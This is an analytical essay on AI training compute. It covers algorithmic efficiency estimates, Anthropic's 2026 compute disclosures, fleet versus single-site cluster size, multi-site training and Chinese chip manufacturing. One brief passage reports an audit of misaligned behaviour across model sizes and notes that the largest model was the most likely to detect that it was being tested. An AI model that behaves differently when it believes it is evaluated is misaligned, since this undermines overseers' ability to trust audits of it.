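### How fast do algorithms improve?

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves when researchers find better model designs, cleaner training data or better training procedures. Multiplying it by compute gives *effective compute*, which determines a model's quality.

A developer can use its own records to measure how much its training methods have improved. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the natural way to do this, using invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. According to the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. The new methods needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so they are about three times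 as efficient.

Outsiders don't have those curves. They collect many models with known or estimated compute, fit a statistical model to the results, and read off how the compute needed for a fixed level shrinks over time. The answers vary enormously:

- Ho and colleagues (2024) used the losses of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level halved about every eight months. That is nearly threefold a year, with a plausible range from about twofold to fivefold.
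- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a common scale even when they had taken different tests, and estimated about sixfold a year. Because their method uses benchmark results, it also picks up gains from reinforcement learning that a study of loss would miss.
- For models released from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to catch up with a level that someone else had already reached fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year on one way of counting.

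The last range depends heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many observers believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When a model is trained inefficiently, the next model to match it will look like a huge advance, even if its methods are ordinary. Without these two models, the result would probably be close to the lower estimates. A follower could still match Grok 3 with far less compute, but that would be due more to how Grok 3 was trained than to the pace of research.

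A more controlled experiment gives a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a published body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, which is less than a doubling each year. The experiment covers only public methods, pretraining and easy benchmarks, and commercial developers don't publish their best ideas.

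These rates determine how long a shortage of compute holds a developer back. The right-hand column below shows how long better methods take to make up for a tenfold shortage, assuming that the developer with less compute gets them as soon as the leader does.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time to offset a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, very small models | about 1.9-fold | 44 months |
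| Ho and colleagues (2024), to 2023 | about 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | about 6-fold | 15 months |
| Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

The table shows how long a follower would need to reach the leader's *present* level, but the leader will have advanced by then. If both have access to the same methods and the ratio of their compute stays at ten to one, the follower stays the same number of months behind. The follower will take longer than the table suggests if it has to rediscover the leader's methods, and may take less time if it can copy them or learn directly from the leader's models.

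Estimates differ on whether compute or algorithms contribute more to progress. According to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, algorithms account for about 55% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, if their efficiency rises sixfold a year, and 43% if it rises threefold. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80% for the algorithmic share. With the same compute growth, even 60% would require efficiency to rise ninefold a year, faster than any of the estimates above except the catch-up range. For that guess to be right, either algorithmic progress must have sped up since the data for those estimates ended, or compute per training run must have grown more slowly at the leading companies.

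### Gains that appear only at large scale

Many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones, but the calculation above treats compute and algorithms as separate and so assumes that a better method helps everyone equally. Davidson illustrates the difference with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model handles each token. In this example, which uses made-up numbers, the design improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

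*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides experimental evidence for this. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations at small scale and could account for less than a 100-fold gain in total. They could explain most of the rest by accounting for scale, mainly because transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, gain a larger advantage over the older LSTM design as compute increases. The gains from many other innovations depended little on scale. Patel and Han's low figure fits this finding, since their runs were about ten million times smaller than a frontier run.

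Part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from using more compute, so a developer with small clusters will get less out of the same published idea. It may also miss the idea if the benefit doesn't show up in the experiments it can run.

This handicap may be modest for a single invention, though it would compound over several. Davidson studied a different question, whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed stock of chips. He concluded that the distortion is small when a company measures its progress every few months, since its compute grows only a few-fold in between. In his example, the gain falls from about threefold to 2.5-fold once both sets of methods use the same compute. The gap between a leader and a follower can be wider than that, but perhaps not wide enough to make the handicap large. If the benefit of mixture of experts in his illustration grew evenly with scale,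 a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get about 1.3 times less from it.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, along with a loss curve, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a statement that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish, its chief architect, said the same on the social network X and added that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude. Many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

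About 32,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if 40% of their peak 16-bit speed went into useful work. The chips would cost around $800 million and lose about $67 million of their value during the run. That number of chips is 2% of what Colossus 2 holds and 40% of what Huawei's Horinger campus holds on paper. The real requirement is somewhat higher because reinforcement learning usually uses a smaller share of the chips' peak speed.

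Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years to rapid algorithmic progress. A model's total training compute is now a much worse guide to its ability than its pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, he even thought that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run, if the productivity of AI research keeps rising. But he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all require it.

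McCandlish concluded that laws in California and New York can miss some of the most capable models because they use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models are subject to safety requirements. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently, though it has no access to its rivals' data. He also acknowledged that the disclosure would put the company at some competitive disadvantage.

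Anthropic's motives are mixed. It benefits from a reputation for efficiency, but it also used the announcement to argue for stricter rules on itself, which a company that wanted only to look good would be unlikely to do. The larger problem is the word "most", because Anthropic released many models in 2026 and the statement doesn't identify which were under the limit.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, pointed this out in a reply to backslashN. The statement is compatible with higher totals for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5 as well. The models below 10^26 FLOP would then be mostly from the Opus line, likely versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of 8-bit arithmetic, and lowered his estimate in response to the news. His new guess is 450 billion active parameters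 and about 60 tokens for each. By the formula for pretraining compute, that gives:

6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is below the limit, as it should be, since Nesov chose the numbers to fit the disclosure.

If Nesov is right, Anthropic's claim is less dramatic than it first appears, because the leading models at any moment may be the ones that used the most compute. He takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5, released in June 2026, and guesses that methods that became available after its pretraining raise efficiency about threefold. A model trained with the newer methods would then need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2.

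None of these totals requires a site like Colossus 2. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy fewer than 100,000 H100s for 90 days. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That run would occupy about 300,000 H100s for 90 days, or a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. A site the size of Horinger would need about 11 months for the same run if Huawei's chips reached their rated speed. This is strong evidence against the claim that a frontier model needs a cluster near the size of the largest. It may still be true that a developer needs a cluster of 100,000 chips or more to finish its biggest runs in time to lead.

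### Evidence that scale still pays

The best evidence for larger models also comes from Anthropic's figures. Its pretraining loss stayed at 0.279 for three versions of Claude Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family, had reached 0.250 by April 2026. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user re-plotted a METR graph of Anthropic's capability scores and found that the scores fit a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

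It isn't clear how much of the jump came from compute. Outside guesses of the compute used to train Mythos, based on Anthropic's total compute, ran as high as 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic attributed the improvement it could identify to advances by its human researchers, but kept the details confidential. More compute and better methods may both have contributed, because a company that finds a better method will often use it first on its largest model.

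OpenAI's loss curve presents the same difficulty. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as confirmation that pretraining still produces gains, after many people had long suspected that it no longer did. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the sudden drop in 2026 to OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for about two years. On this account, OpenAI could then apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute almost at once, first in a model code-named Spud around March and then in bigger runs. If so, part of the steep drop is a delayed return on compute, and the curve will not stay as steep.

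The drop in log-perplexity has had large consequences. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and links its groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model at about 0.76. It expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November.

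Reinforcement learning remains a rival explanation for part of the recent gains in capability. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist thinks the simplest reading is that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later. This would explain why progress sped up before Mythos, but not why the loss fell, since reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the stage that the loss measures.

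Larger pretrained models also seem to show less misaligned behavior. Anthropic put four of its recent models through the same later stages of training and then audited them for such behavior. Scores fell with each step up in size, from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

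Developers' plans may be the best evidence that more training compute still buys capability. Anthropic knows better than anyone what it can achieve with 10^26 FLOP, and it still plans to use more. It has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times his figure for Fable 5. A company wouldn't plan a run that large unless it expected gains that better algorithms alone would not deliver as soon.

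### Have the largest sites produced the best models?

On November 10, Anthropic's newly released Fable 5.2 ranked first on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Willison (2026) noted, ahead of every model from SpaceXAI and Meta. If cluster size were sufficient, SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, should be ahead, and Meta, the only user of Prometheus, should be near the top. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the AECI, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. The real gap could be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model reached 186.3 in November.

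A ranking by training compute looks quite different from one by capability. The seven models with the highest compute estimates in Epoch AI's database all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and none from Anthropic, which leads in capability. A Claude model might belong among the seven, because the database has no figure for about half of all notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. After the December disclosures, though, it is unlikely that many Claude models do.

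Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the two models that distort the catch-up estimates, are also the clearest examples of what compute can and can't achieve. xAI and Meta each got close to the frontier with an enormous training run, even though their methods were probably less efficient than their rivals'. A newcomer with enough money could try the same, but these runs did not give either company a lasting lead.

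Timing could partly explain why SpaceXAI isn't in front. Colossus 2 passed a million H100e only in mid-2026, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, not counting the later stages of training. A model that made full use of the site might not appear until 2027. But xAI had the world's leading cluster in March 2025, and more than a year and a half later it still isn't in front. SpaceXAI would also have little reason to share Colossus 2 with a stronger competitor such as Anthropic if owning the chips were enough to lead.

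OpenAI better fits the view that compute is sufficient. It has about a million H100e at Abilene and the highest estimated training compute of any developer, and its models are near the top of the indexes. Together, the four companies suggest that compute helps developers with good methods much more than those without them.

Even without its share of Colossus 2, Anthropic can use almost 1.5 million H100e, so it isn't an example of winning with little compute. One giant cluster can't explain its advantage over SpaceXAI and Meta, but its large total compute, most of which is free for other work while a model trains, may explain much of it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which ten times the research compute, with the same researchers, would make software progress about 2.8 times as fast.

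## What is a very large cluster needed for?

A site with 1.1 million H100e, roughly what Colossus 2 had in June, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days. Each H100e performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits. If 40% of that speed goes into useful work, the run takes:

10^26 / (1.1 × 10^6 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 230,000 seconds ≈ 2.7 days

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the site could train more than 130 such models a year. Even GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest public estimate of training compute, would take 25 days. A company that used a site like this only to train the models it releases could leave it idle for most of the year.

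A developer couldn't use all these chips efficiently on one run. Training adjusts the model after each batch of text. Using more chips at once means larger batches, and beyond some size a larger batch hardly improves the adjustment. Breakdowns also become more frequent as chips are added. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 440,000 B200s, which make up 1.1 million H100e, would stop about every seven minutes. Developers therefore have good reason to give a run only part of a site and use the rest for other work.

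### The work around a final run

Much of that other work is experiments. Researchers try new ideas in small runs and repeat the promising ones in bigger runs, because some gains appear only at large scale. Most ideas fail. With a large stock of chips, researchers can run many of these tests at once. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a million H100e would be enough for dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

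If researchers also discover a bug in the code or data several weeks into a big run, they have to return to an earlier copy of the model or start again. The FLOP total for a finished model normally leaves out the abandoned work.

In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating many attempts at each task, which a program or another model then grades. Developers also need trial runs to find out which tasks and grading rules work, and the compute for those runs isn't counted in the released model's total.

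Developers also use models to write training text, called synthetic data, for other models. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on it takes about 6, but developers may discard much of the text. If they keep one token in ten and the two models are the same size, writing the data takes over three times as much computation as training on the tokens they keep.

Serving customers also takes compute, and OpenAI has around a billion of them. AI agents now carry out part of the research as well. Agents at Anthropic made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Each agent needs chips to run on and more chips for any experiment it starts, so a compute lead may compound.

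### How developers divide their compute

AI companies' use of compute is usually divided into serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Epoch AI has worked out the split for three companies from press reports and stock market filings. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. The newest figures for Anthropic come from its IPO filing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion.

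| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Compute for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third |
| MiniMax | first nine months of 2025 | $142 million (79%) | $38 million (21%) |
| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | $183 million (95%) | $9 million (5%) |

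Anthropic seems to have used a smaller share of its compute to serve customers in 2026 than in 2025, even though its revenue grew enormously. The figures for the two periods come from different kinds of accounts, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. Either way, Anthropic did not have to give up research to meet demand, and it has kept adding compute quickly. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute spending for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, more than for the whole first half.

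The Chinese companies spent an even larger share on R&D, mainly because they had few paying customers, but they spent far less in absolute terms. At their 2025 rates, Z.ai would spend about $366 million a year on R&D compute and MiniMax about $190 million. Anthropic's $4.1 billion was 11 times Z.ai's figure and more than 20 times MiniMax's.

None of these accounts separates final training runs from the rest of R&D. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and a rough calculation suggests the same for Anthropic now. Anthropic began 2026 with the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, those chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Ten final runs of 10^26 FLOP each would use 7% of that. Anthropic's largest models may have needed several times 10^26 FLOP, but its fleet also grew during the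 year, so final runs probably still account for a minor share.

In September 2026 Anthropic partly disclosed how it allocates its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers measure how much of the R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. In the week of July 13 to 20, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI R&D went to safety research, IT之家 reports. Within the R&D that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute for its safety classifiers, which screen what users and models write. It also points out that safety research often needs less compute than training. A single week is a small sample, and one big training run could lower the safety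 share.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers publish a full breakdown of how they use their compute and have an independent auditor verify it. Its sample disclosure, which uses invented numbers, assigns 64% to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% to idle chips. The 19% for customers is consistent with what Anthropic told investors.

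### The fleets behind the models

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute the five American developers with the largest fleets had at the end of 2025. The totals cover research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
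| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of power. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rents roughly the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year, allows a few months for installation, and calculates how many chips that power could run. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100e, only 6% less.

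The figure for Anthropic is less reliable. It starts from 1.4 GW, a number in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Epoch AI widened the interval because OpenAI has an interest in how big its rival looks. For Google and Meta, it is hard to divide the parent company's chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing which ads and videos to show.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. The rest of the compute went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and AI for images, biology or robotics.

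A national total is therefore a poor guide to what a country's best developers can use. The American lead includes chips that select posts for Instagram, and China uses chips for similar purposes. American companies could move some of these chips to frontier work if they had to, but for now the compute of the leading developers is a more informative measure.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In the most famous misreading of a training cost, many people concluded that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, could build a leading model for under $6 million, and that American companies were wasting their money. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

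DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure was for training V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time. The figure assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour. According to the V3 paper, it covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the later reinforcement learning that produced R1.

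The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers. It counted at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, along with 10,000 older A100s. The server bill is about 290 times the quoted cost of V3, but the full bill overstates what V3 cost, because servers last for years and do many jobs. If they last three years, the hardware costs about $540 million a year, and V3's final training run cost about 1% of that.

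Counting in chips gives a similar result. DeepSeek's H100s, H800s and H20s add up to about 24,500 H100e, enough to do the V3 run in under five days. Like the owner of Colossus 2, but on a much smaller scale, DeepSeek needed only a small fraction of its compute for the final run.

None of this means that DeepSeek lied. V3's design suits chips with slow connections, which CSIS takes as strong evidence that DeepSeek did train it on H800s. The cost of the final training run is useful for judging how efficient a training method is, but it doesn't include everything a company must spend to become able to train V3.

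DeepSeek's whole fleet was still small by American standards. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, some 16 times as many. DeepSeek came close to American models with far less hardware, which is evidence against the claim that size is necessary. But it still had tens of thousands of good chips and a billion-dollar hardware bill, which few organizations in China could have afforded.

### Compute at the time of use

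A finished model can often do more if its user pays for more computing, because it can then reason for longer, check its work, recover from a mistake or make several separate attempts. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect by giving the same models larger and larger token budgets.

One of its tests is a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated computer network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Anyone who had stopped the test at 10 million tokens would have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

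The effect also appears in shorter tasks. For each model, AISI estimated how long a cyber task could be, in hours of human work, before the model's success rate dropped below 80%. For the best current models, the limit was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so whoever has the better models also gets more out of each extra chip.

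Extra compute does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails. Agents can do this in cyberattacks and software development, which makes the finding relevant to national security.

A single attempt on the cyber range needs very little hardware. Take Nesov's guess of 450 billion active parameters for an Opus-class Claude model, and suppose the model has to produce all 30 million tokens itself:

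2 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^7 = 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP

An H100 would take about 75 hours to do this at 10% of peak speed, which allows for the time that chips spend waiting for memory. At $2 an hour, that would cost $150. A huge fleet is needed when there are many such attempts. A million of them would occupy 1.1 million H100e for nearly three days, about as long as the training run at the beginning of this section.

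Two countries could therefore have equally good models and get very different amounts of work from them. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, but anyone who downloads one still needs chips to run it. The gap in total compute still matters here, but the size of the largest site hardly does, because separate attempts can run at different sites.

### Why training favors a single site

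Training is the only use that might need all its chips in one place. How strong that need is depends on how the developer divides the work, and large runs usually combine three ways of dividing it.

- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplications within one layer of the model, and they have to combine their results several times per layer.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few successive layers and passes its results on to the next group.
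- In data parallelism, each group has a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The groups then average their proposed adjustments, called gradients, before the next step.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a signal needs at least 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km. Splitting every layer of a 100-layer model between two sites that far apart would require about 400 exchanges per batch, and the chips would wait at least 2 seconds for them, many times longer than the arithmetic takes. This is why developers keep this kind of splitting, called tensor parallelism, within a server or rack, where the links are shortest and fastest.

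Distance matters much less for averaging gradients, because the averaging happens only once per step and a step can last many seconds. The difficulty is the amount of data. A model with a trillion parameters has a trillion gradients, so at 2 bytes each, every site has to send 16 trillion bits per step. If a step takes 10 seconds and the transfer runs in the background, the connection has to carry 1.6 trillion bits a second in each direction. Four of the network cards that typically connect H100s could handle that. Over hundreds of kilometers, it takes dedicated fiber and expensive optical equipment, but a large company can buy both.

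Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites. Distant sites can run the model on tasks and send back the text it produces, which is tiny compared with gradients. They need an updated copy of the model only occasionally. As reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training, the case for putting all the chips in one place has weakened.

### Training across several sites

The straightforward way to train on several sites is to give each a full copy of the model and average the gradients after every step. This produces the same result as training on one site, but every site has to wait for the slowest, so one bad connection or one group of older chips delays all the others.

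In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a looser method called DiLoCo. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, 500 in the main experiment, before the groups average their changes. In the example above, this would cut average traffic from 1.6 trillion bits a second to about 3 billion, which an ordinary commercial connection can carry. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient. DeepMind's first experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters, so they did not show how well the method would work for frontier models.

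American companies have trained commercial models across several sites. Google's 2023 report on Gemini describes training the largest model across multiple data centers, with data parallelism between groups of chips. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pretrained GPT-4.5 in several data centers at once. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network linking its Fairwater site in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin so that both could work on the same training jobs. Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus also consist of several campuses with fast links between them. *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis puts these two clusters at the top of its ranking of AI data centers because it counts linked campuses as one supercomputer.

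Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers about 1,000 km apart at 96% of the single-site speed. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a variant of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents. That run showed that the method works over very long distances, but it took only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

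China's best-known claim comes from Liu Yunjie, director of the Future Network Test Facility, a state-built research network that connects 40 cities. In December 2025 he said that data centers on the network could work together over 2,000 km at 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. His example was a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that needs 500,000 training steps. He said each step takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it.

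The numbers are consistent. At 16 seconds a step, the run lasts 93 days, and an extra 20 seconds per step would add almost four months. Latency is not an obstacle, because a signal covers 2,000 km in 10 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of a step. For 500 billion parameters, each site would have to send half a trillion bits a second, which modern fiber can easily carry. Nvidia's 96% efficiency over half that distance also makes the claim plausible.

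The 98% efficiency claim is weaker than it sounds, however, because you can't tell from the percentage alone how many chips were used. That efficiency would be routine with a few hundred chips at each site and a major achievement with 50,000. It is also measured relative to a single Chinese site, so if the chips there reach only a small part of their rated speed, the chips in the linked sites do too. Long training steps also make 98% easier to reach, because they leave more time to send the gradients in the background.

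If the claim does hold at scale, Huawei's Horinger campus and the two Chinese sites that may match it would together have around 240,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days if the chips reached 40% of their rated speed. Combining the sites would be harder in practice because they have different owners, other customers and perhaps different chips. A good network can link scattered chips into a larger cluster, but China's chip supply would still limit the cluster's size.

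### The largest site or the fleet?

A developer's total number of chips is a better measure of its strength than the size of its largest cluster. Developers can run experiments, generate synthetic data, serve customers and run agents on chips at separate sites, and these uses take up most of the compute. Reinforcement learning needs only loose connections between chips, and companies have already split pretraining between sites.

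The five American developers fit this view, since fleet size predicts the ranking of their models better than site size does. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet but the most concentrated, with about 550,000 of its 615,000 H100e at two sites in Memphis. Anthropic had twice as much compute, with only about 40% of it at its largest known site, and OpenAI had the most. OpenAI and Anthropic now have the strongest models. This doesn't settle the matter, because there are only five companies, and because a company with good models earns more and can then rent more chips.

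The largest site matters more if training runs keep growing. Under the same assumptions as before, 1.1 million H100e would take 40 days to perform the 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP that Nesov guesses for Anthropic's next frontier model. A site like Horinger would take about 18 months, and the model would be out of date by then. To match such a run, a Chinese developer would have to join several sites or rent a bigger one abroad. So far, though, a cluster of 100,000 H100e could have finished the training runs behind most leading models in about a month.

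The roughly tenfold gap between the leading developers' fleets therefore matters more to the race between the two countries than the gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger, which reached eighteenfold in October when Colossus 2 grew to 1.475 million H100e. Even the smaller gap puts China at a disadvantage. A developer with a tenth of the compute may manage one excellent final training run, as DeepSeek did, but it can test fewer ideas beforehand and has less compute for customers and agents afterwards.

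## Can Chinese chips fill clusters of frontier size?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with as much compute as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. A single site with all of them would have about 60% of the compute of Colossus 2. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, with as much compute as 23 million H100s. Huawei's output, measured in compute, is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

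Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip has about a seventh of the compute of Nvidia's. Its newest model, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Manufacturing accounts for both the smaller number of chips and their lower performance.

### Coarser circuits and more defects

A chip's speed depends largely on how many transistors fit on it. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers meaning denser transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimeter with its 3 nm-class process. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits 113 million with its best mass-produced process, which is in the 5–7 nm class.

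The machines that print the finest circuits come almost exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements for the missing machines until after 2030. TSMC will keep improving too, so SMIC's chips will probably have about half the transistor density of TSMC's for the rest of the decade.

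SMIC also throws away more of what it makes. Its yield, the share of dies that work, was reportedly below 50% for 7 nm chips in 2025, against 90% at TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Large dies suffer most, because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the relationship is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm² and an assumed yield of 70%. Applying the same defect rate to larger dies gives:

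| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (two per chip) | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (two per chip) | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 12% |

Huawei seems to have designed the 950 with this in mind. On these numbers, a wafer, the disc of silicon from which dies are cut, provides more than three times as many working 950s as older 910Cs, but each 950 has about a third less compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire saw this drop as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or even all of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips.

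### The dies from Taiwan

TSMC is not allowed to make advanced AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through the Chinese company Sophgo. TSMC says it followed the rules. It stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

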